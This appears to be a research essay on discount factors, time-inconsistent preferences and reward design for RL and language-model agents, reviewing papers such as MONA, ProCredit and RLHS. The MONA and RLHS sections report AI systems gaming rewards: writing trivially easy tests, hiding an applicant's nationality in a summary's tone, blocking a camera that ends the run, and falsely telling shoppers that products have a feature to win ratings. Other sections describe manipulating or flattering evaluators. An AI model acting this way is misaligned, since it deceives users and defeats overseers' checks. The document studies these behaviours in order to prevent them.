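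An older approach, from Kobayashi's *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework* (2021), changes the learning rule to adjust the discount at each step according to the estimated value of the current state. In 50 trials per method, it did better than a standard agent with γ = 0.99 at balancing a pole on a cart, but worse at swinging up a two-link arm.

### Updating the weights as time passes

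The agent built by Fedus and colleagues is in effect a naive agent, because it gives its learners the same weights at every step, as if each moment were the start of the task. *Decoupling Time and Risk* corrects this by multiplying each learner's weight by that learner's γ after every step and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Millner and Heal's rule for keeping a group to its plan updates people's weights in the same way.

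Two learners are enough to show the effect on the shortcut. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.99 has a weight of 0.7 and one with γ = 0.999 has a weight of 0.3. From 100 steps away, the combined gain is 10.6 and the combined loss is 16.6, so the agent plans to refuse the shortcut.

| On arrival | Weight on γ = 0.99 | Weight on γ = 0.999 | Cost of the failure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.30 | 18.7 | Takes the shortcut |
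| Updated weights | 0.49 | 0.51 | 31.5 | Refuses |

With updated weights, the agent is resolute, so it needs a clock.

Across 50 Atari games, the corrected agent did better than the original method in 39, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. Part of this gain came from giving the corrected agent the time as an input. When the original method also received this input, the corrected agent did better in 33 games and the median improvement fell to 8%.

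The corrected agent also beat an ordinary exponential agent with γ = 0.99 in 40 games, with a median improvement of 51.3%. That comparison favours the corrected agent, because the exponential agent had no clock and learned about only one horizon. Another agent without a clock learned about all ten horizons but always acted on the longest one. The corrected agent beat it in 36 games, with a median improvement of 17%.

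These results show how well the agent plays games, but not whether it would satisfy a person with hyperbolic preferences. Training lasted 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. The method currently works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

More surprisingly, the paper reports that hyperbolic discounting doesn't always favour earlier rewards. In a small grid, agents chose among six targets, most of them gambles, at increasing distances. Switching from exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic weights with k = 1 made an agent that didn't mind risk choose a nearer target. The same switch made two agents that disliked risk choose a more distant target with a higher worst-case payoff, because the hyperbolic curve falls more slowly later on. A designer therefore can't predict the effect of a discount function without considering the agent's attitude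 to risk.

### Planning without the Bellman equation

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, give up the Bellman equation altogether. They write D(s, t) for the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. The recursion requires the weights to multiply across any intermediate time u:

D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t)

The hyperbolic weights in the shortcut example fail this test. Measured directly from the start, the failure at step 600 has a weight of 1/7, or 0.143. Multiplying the weight from the start to the shortcut at step 100 by the weight from there to the failure gives 1/2 × 1/6, or 0.083.

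Their method first trains a rough policy by simulating many runs and adjusting the policy to increase the discounted reward. Then, for each decision, it simulates more runs from the current situation, discounting rewards from that moment. It calculates how a small change in the situation would alter the future reward, and averages this over the runs. It then chooses the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the future. This last step comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result in control theory that doesn't need a value for every state.

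Ko and Huh tested the method on an investor with hyperbolic preferences who decides how much to consume and how much to invest in risky assets. The correct answer was the sophisticated agent's solution, a plan that the investor will still want to follow at each later date. The method's average error in consumption was 0.0035, compared with 0.064 for the best competing method and 0.47 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

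However, the sophisticated solution can be bad even when it is computed accurately. If the agent in our example can't remove the shortcut, the sophisticated solution is to take it. The method also requires a simulator or learned model that can calculate the effect of small changes. It therefore suits investment and robot control better than writing software, where changing one character can break a program.

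### How developers train language-model agents

Most developers avoid these difficulties by setting γ to 1 and giving one reward at the end. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which an agent takes a series of actions, submits a final answer, and receives 1 or 0 for the whole run. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has the agent attempt the same task several times. It reinforces every turn of the attempts that scored above the group's average and discourages every turn of the others.

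*GEM* points out that treating a whole interaction as one action fixes γ at 1 and removes any incentive to finish quickly. Developers who use GRPO have instead tuned the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour.

Under this arrangement, the agent should learn to refuse the shortcut if the failure happens before scoring. If the run ends after 300 steps, the failure has no influence, because ending a run has the same effect as applying a discount factor of 0 to everything that follows, even when the official γ is 1.

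*TRACE* (2026) notes that a single reward doesn't identify which turns made success more or less likely. For this reason, several recent methods add rewards during the task, which makes the choice of γ important again.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements in *ProCredit*. They trained agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent might have to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off all the others. Automatic checks decide whether the agent succeeded. During training, they ran these checks after every turn, rewarding the turn for any increase in the share passed and penalising it for any decrease. They also kept a final reward for success.

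The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks that agents of three sizes completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Final reward only (GRPO) | Progress rewards, γ = 1 | Progress rewards, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 improved completion for all three models, by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points. The exact sizes are uncertain because results with γ = 0.95 varied considerably between training runs.

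Ma and colleagues attribute the discounted agents' lower accuracy to a "length tax", the same penalty that discounting imposes on long answers. With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful run receives 63% of the final reward if the run has ten turns, but only 23% if it has 30. The discounted agents' runs were 9% shorter than GRPO's for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the middle one, and the agents lost accuracy mostly on medium and hard tasks.

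Discounting progress rewards can also let an agent gain reward from progress that doesn't last. Suppose an early turn passes a check and earns 0.2, but a side effect breaks the same check 20 turns later and the agent loses 0.2. The two cancel out when γ = 1, but with γ = 0.95 the early turn still has a net reward of 0.13.

Adding the final amount of progress to each run's score did not consistently improve on GRPO. The agents had to receive the reward on the turn when they made progress. This also helped when every attempt in a group failed, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the scores are equal. For the smallest model, 55% of these groups contained attempts that had made different amounts of progress.

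Other developers do discount rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts them from turn to turn, citing traditional practice in reinforcement learning. The success of γ = 0.99 in *Turn-PPO* doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' result, because over ten turns that discount still leaves the first turn with 91% of the final reward.

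Such mild discounting may look harmless only because the test runs are short. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that researchers have evaluated methods for assigning credit to individual actions on runs of 5 to 30 turns. With γ = 0.99, the last reward in a 30-turn run has 75% of its full weight when viewed from the first turn. In a 500-turn run, it has less than 1%. A developer could find that 0.99 works best in short experiments, use it on a much longer task, and end up with an agent that takes the shortcut.

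Most of these methods assume a dependable signal of success or failure, which a learned reward may not provide. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes assigning credit under an uncertain reward model as largely unsolved.

### Optimising one step at a time

An agent that looks far ahead can find long plans that earn high rewards in ways nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to γ = 0, but that reward includes an evaluator's prediction of how useful the action will be later.

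To score the shortcut, the agent adds its immediate gain of 20 to the evaluator's approval. If the evaluator foresees the failure and counts it in full, the approval is −100 and the agent refuses. If the evaluator misses the bug, or discounts the failure at 0.99 per step, the agent takes the shortcut. With this method, the evaluator's judgement therefore determines how time is valued, instead of the agent's γ.

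Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- *Writing tests and code.* A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.
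- *Reviewing loans.* A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.
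- *Pushing boxes.* In a small grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the run. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

MONA still doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers to the tests. Making each step smaller reduces what an agent can do unnoticed, but the evaluator then has to predict consequences many steps away. If the 500 steps of our example counted as one step, MONA would offer no protection against a harmful plan within them.

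The evaluator's approval also has to be a prediction. When the researchers based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent again learned to pass on the nationality. But an agent that can't learn from outcomes will miss good strategies that its evaluator doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's move 37, which initially looked like a mistake to expert Go players. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks at the time too limited to justify its drawbacks.

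A compromise is to let the agent plan over a fixed number of steps and rely on approval for everything after that. In the box-pushing task, planning further ahead made cheating more common, but it also helped when the approval was inaccurate.

Learning the approval from data is harder than these experiments suggest. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed that agents cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA and perfect approval. In small pilot experiments, the best learned approval model also prevented all observed cheating, but the agent pushed in one box as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The learned model removed the incentive to cheat but did not provide enough foresight for the agent to complete the task reliably.

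## Which of an evaluator's conflicting judgements should count

People can judge the same event differently before, during and after it, so an agent that relies on their approval also depends on when they give it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

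More data about Alice wouldn't settle what the assistant should do, since a perfect model of her would predict both requests. There is something to be said for each of these options:

- *The earlier plan*: Alice made it with no burger in front of her, and she made it because she expected to be tempted.
- *The present wish*: Alice is the one who will eat the meal or go without, and she may have learned something since, such as good news from her doctor.
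- *The later verdict*: only afterwards does she know how the meal and its consequences turned out.
- *A compromise*: each of these judgements is Alice's, so each should have some weight.
- *Reflection*: the assistant should do what Alice would endorse after considering all of her judgements together.

### A person with two kinds of reward

*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Stuart Armstrong, 2017) describes a person who receives a long-term and a short-term reward at each step. The person discounts the long-term reward by a factor γ_L per step and the short-term one by a smaller factor γ_S, and starts the discounting again from the present every day. Pitis's procrastinator, who keeps planning to start work tomorrow, fits this description. Work (worth 0.3 per step) is the long-term reward, and play (worth 0.5) is the short-term one.

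One fix is to freeze today's weights. As under Millner and Heal's rule for groups, the original plan then stands, so the procrastinator plays once and works forever after. Armstrong objects that this almost entirely destroys one of the person's sources of reward.

In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy defends freezing as correct by definition, because someone who designs an agent today will prefer one that pursues what they want today. But the same person could use this argument tomorrow to justify a different agent, so it doesn't help a designer who has judgements from both days and must choose between them.

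Another repair is to *balance* the rewards by giving both the same discount factor. The procrastinator then plays forever whatever the factor is, because play is worth more than work at every step. With γ = 0.9, for example, playing forever is worth 5 and working forever is worth 3. This repair makes the procrastinator consistent only by removing their wish to work.

Armstrong's last suggestion starts from how people see their own lives. Someone who sees a short-term pleasure as a sin may want to be rid of it, which leads back to freezing. Someone who sees it as a quirk may want about as much of it as they have now, and someone who sees it as an indulgence may want slightly less. The designer would look for a reward that produces the desired mix in typical circumstances. This seems closer to what people want, but behaviour doesn't show whether a person sees the pleasure as a sin or a quirk,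 so the designer has to ask them.

### Judgements that the agent has changed

Armstrong's person always enjoys the same things. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the rewards themselves can change, and the agent's actions can change them.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing this content at −100 and the system doing nothing at 0. Seeing the content once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. The table shows the value of showing him conspiracy theories for five steps in a row.

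| Whose judgement counts | Value of five exposures | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's before the first exposure | −500 | Nothing |
| Bob's at the time of each exposure | −100 + 400 = +300 | Shows them |
| Bob's after the last exposure | +500 | Shows them |

An equal compromise doesn't protect Bob, since the average of the three values is +100.

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use something like the middle row, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual way of training language models to the last row, since people judge a response after reading it. A model can then earn reward by flattering evaluators or hiding information from them.

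The agent's discount factor γ affects how much it gains by altering Bob. If his judgement at each moment counts, showing him conspiracy theories forever is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive for any γ above 0.5. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that looks far enough ahead will permanently change a person if the altered person would give higher average rewards in the long run than the unaltered person ever could. So the high γ that stops a coding agent from skipping its tests can also give an agent a reason to manipulate its evaluators.

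A short horizon also causes problems. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but later reduces users' trust in a recommender system, so an agent that considers only the next click will use clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Serving the earlier judgement isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his preferences, the agent will work to keep him one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he dislikes every moment of being a poet.

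Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious lets the agent act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition, so the agent does nothing.

Yet forbidding all influence would be a mistake. The agent might offer piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, to someone who hates the first lesson and loves the rest. The numbers could be the same in both cases, but many people would want the agent to give the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical description of a situation sometimes can't determine which judgement should count.

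### Waiting for the outcome

The case for later verdicts is most convincing when people change their minds because they have learned a fact. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this in *RLHS* (2025) with chatbots that help people shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the chatbot which models have it. If the customer rates the chatbot before the television arrives, the chatbot can earn a good rating by claiming that they all do.

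Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. The simulator isn't given what the chatbot said about the products, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. For training, a large language model stood in for the customers and evaluators and provided 10,000 comparisons per task.

In the experiments, a customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. In one experiment, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to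 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted each return as regret.

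| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one of them led most of its buyers to make purchases they regretted. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can matter a lot. However, the researchers assigned the buyers' requirements, so there was a correct answer and nobody's tastes could change. The purchases were also hypothetical.

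Evidence from everyday use points the same way but is much weaker. In the field study from *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with language models, then to rate them again when they received a related email. The study collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 pairs and rose in 8. Of the five measures tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and one such result in five could easily be chance.

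The participants' explanations for revising their ratings are more informative. One had confidently repeated a chatbot's answer about a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from a colleague that the policy was no longer in force. Others had tried the advice or checked it against other sources. These revisions are corrections, so there is little reason for a reward model to favor the first rating.

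How long should evaluators wait? Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see outcomes for N steps, the error in the difference between two options is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. An evaluator judging a long task in hindsight therefore has to consider several of the agent's effective horizons.

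### Later verdicts can be wrong too

The theorem assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed and that they discount exponentially. Hindsight can then correct a false prediction, but it can't resolve a conflict between two sets of values. For example, Bob could see every consequence of becoming a conspiracy theorist and still give it the highest rating.

Something similar seems to happen to real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand at severe risk of distorting beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

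Some users who sent personal messages drafted by the AI regretted it afterwards and said that the messages didn't sound like them. A later verdict would catch these cases. By contrast, most users who acted on a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed went on believing it. Their later verdicts would have rewarded the AI for misleading them. (The researchers could see only what users said within a single conversation, so they may have missed regret that came later.)

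Both memory, as the peak-end rule describes, and the act of choosing can also distort later judgements. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People who have invested in a failing project also tend to persist with it for too long. An agent that persuades a hesitant user to accept its plan may therefore earn a better rating later, even if the alternative was just as good.

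None of this makes ratings given in the moment more reliable. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that users felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations with AI designed to seek a relationship with them than with AI designed to avoid one. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and long-term well-being didn't improve. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) discusses whether such systems should cater to users' immediate preferences or challenge them for their long-term benefit.

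### An adviser more patient than the client

Lawyers have long dealt with a version of this problem. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or investment adviser, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care on another person's behalf. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how to build AI systems that meet such duties.

Benthall and Shekman distinguish two interpretations of loyalty. Under the *obedience* model, the fiduciary follows instructions, so Alice's assistant would order the fast food, at least if the latest instruction counts. Under the *best-interests* model, the fiduciary uses its discretion to serve the client. They prefer the second for AI because users can't anticipate or monitor everything a complex system does, so their instructions are always incomplete. An email provider already acts this way when it keeps deleted messages for a while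 in case the user deleted them by accident.

One suggestion is that a fiduciary could help correct its client's time inconsistency. Investment advisers encourage clients to consider the long term, in effect recommending what the clients would do if they discounted the future less. An AI system could similarly infer a person's rewards assuming one discount factor, then base its advice on the same rewards with a higher one.

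One objection is that this is paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, even if it means well. The objection applies more strongly to correcting impatience than to correcting inconsistency. Someone who plans to save and then spends the money has contradicted themselves, so an adviser who defends the plan is at least defending something the client wanted. But a person who always discounts by 10% a year violates no axiom of rational choice, so an adviser who treats them as if they discounted by 2% is replacing their values with someone else's.

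There is also the technical objection that rewards inferred from behaviour under one discount function can lead to the wrong actions under another, as Skalse and Abate showed. The patient adviser might therefore recommend things the client wouldn't want at any level of patience.

The law sometimes avoids these questions by setting a standard. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, a trustee serves beneficiaries by following accepted investment theory, and doesn't have to sell a company's shares because one beneficiary objects to its politics. Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that such standards can ignore important differences between people.

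Paternalism is less of a concern when the system only advises. If the assistant reminds Alice of her plan and she still wants the burger, she can have it. An assistant that refuses to order it takes that choice away, but Alice asked for this restriction herself, rather than having a designer impose it. The assistant could ask her how she wants to cancel the rule when she makes it. She might choose a one-day wait, which would keep her from acting on most cravings but still let her respond to her doctor's good news.

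A fiduciary also has to know whom it serves. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a medical AI that owes loyalty to patients but not to the staff who operate it. Similarly, an agent should serve a company's users rather than the paid evaluator who rates transcripts on their behalf. If the evaluator is impatient because of the pay or the workload, the agent's duty of loyalty doesn't require it to be impatient too.

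### Asking why the judgement changed

Designers could often choose between an evaluator's conflicting judgements if they knew why she had changed her mind. If she learned something true, her later judgement is better informed. If she is only tired or hungry, her earlier plan should count for more. If her values have changed for reasons of her own, her present wish should count for more. If the agent caused the change, its reward shouldn't depend on the resulting approval unless she would have agreed to that kind of influence beforehand, as a piano student agrees to a teacher's influence.

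Choices alone rarely show why a person's judgements conflict. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons, spread over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice was difficult.

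In a study by Keswani and colleagues, many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The researchers couldn't tell which, and they consider this a fundamental limit of learning from choices alone. They recommend also collecting people's reasons.

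Asking evaluators for their reasons would bring designers closer to the judgement those evaluators endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran argue that people have several kinds of preference at once, from passing urges to lasting values, and that AI systems should influence them only in ways they endorse on reflection. A designer could show evaluators their conflicting judgements side by side, along with what they learned and what the agent did in between, and ask which judgement they stand by.

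This wouldn't settle every case, because reflection also happens at a particular time. The original Bob and the converted Bob could both reflect carefully and still disagree. The agent also shouldn't run the exercise, since choosing what evaluators see and earning reward from their answers would give it an incentive to steer them.
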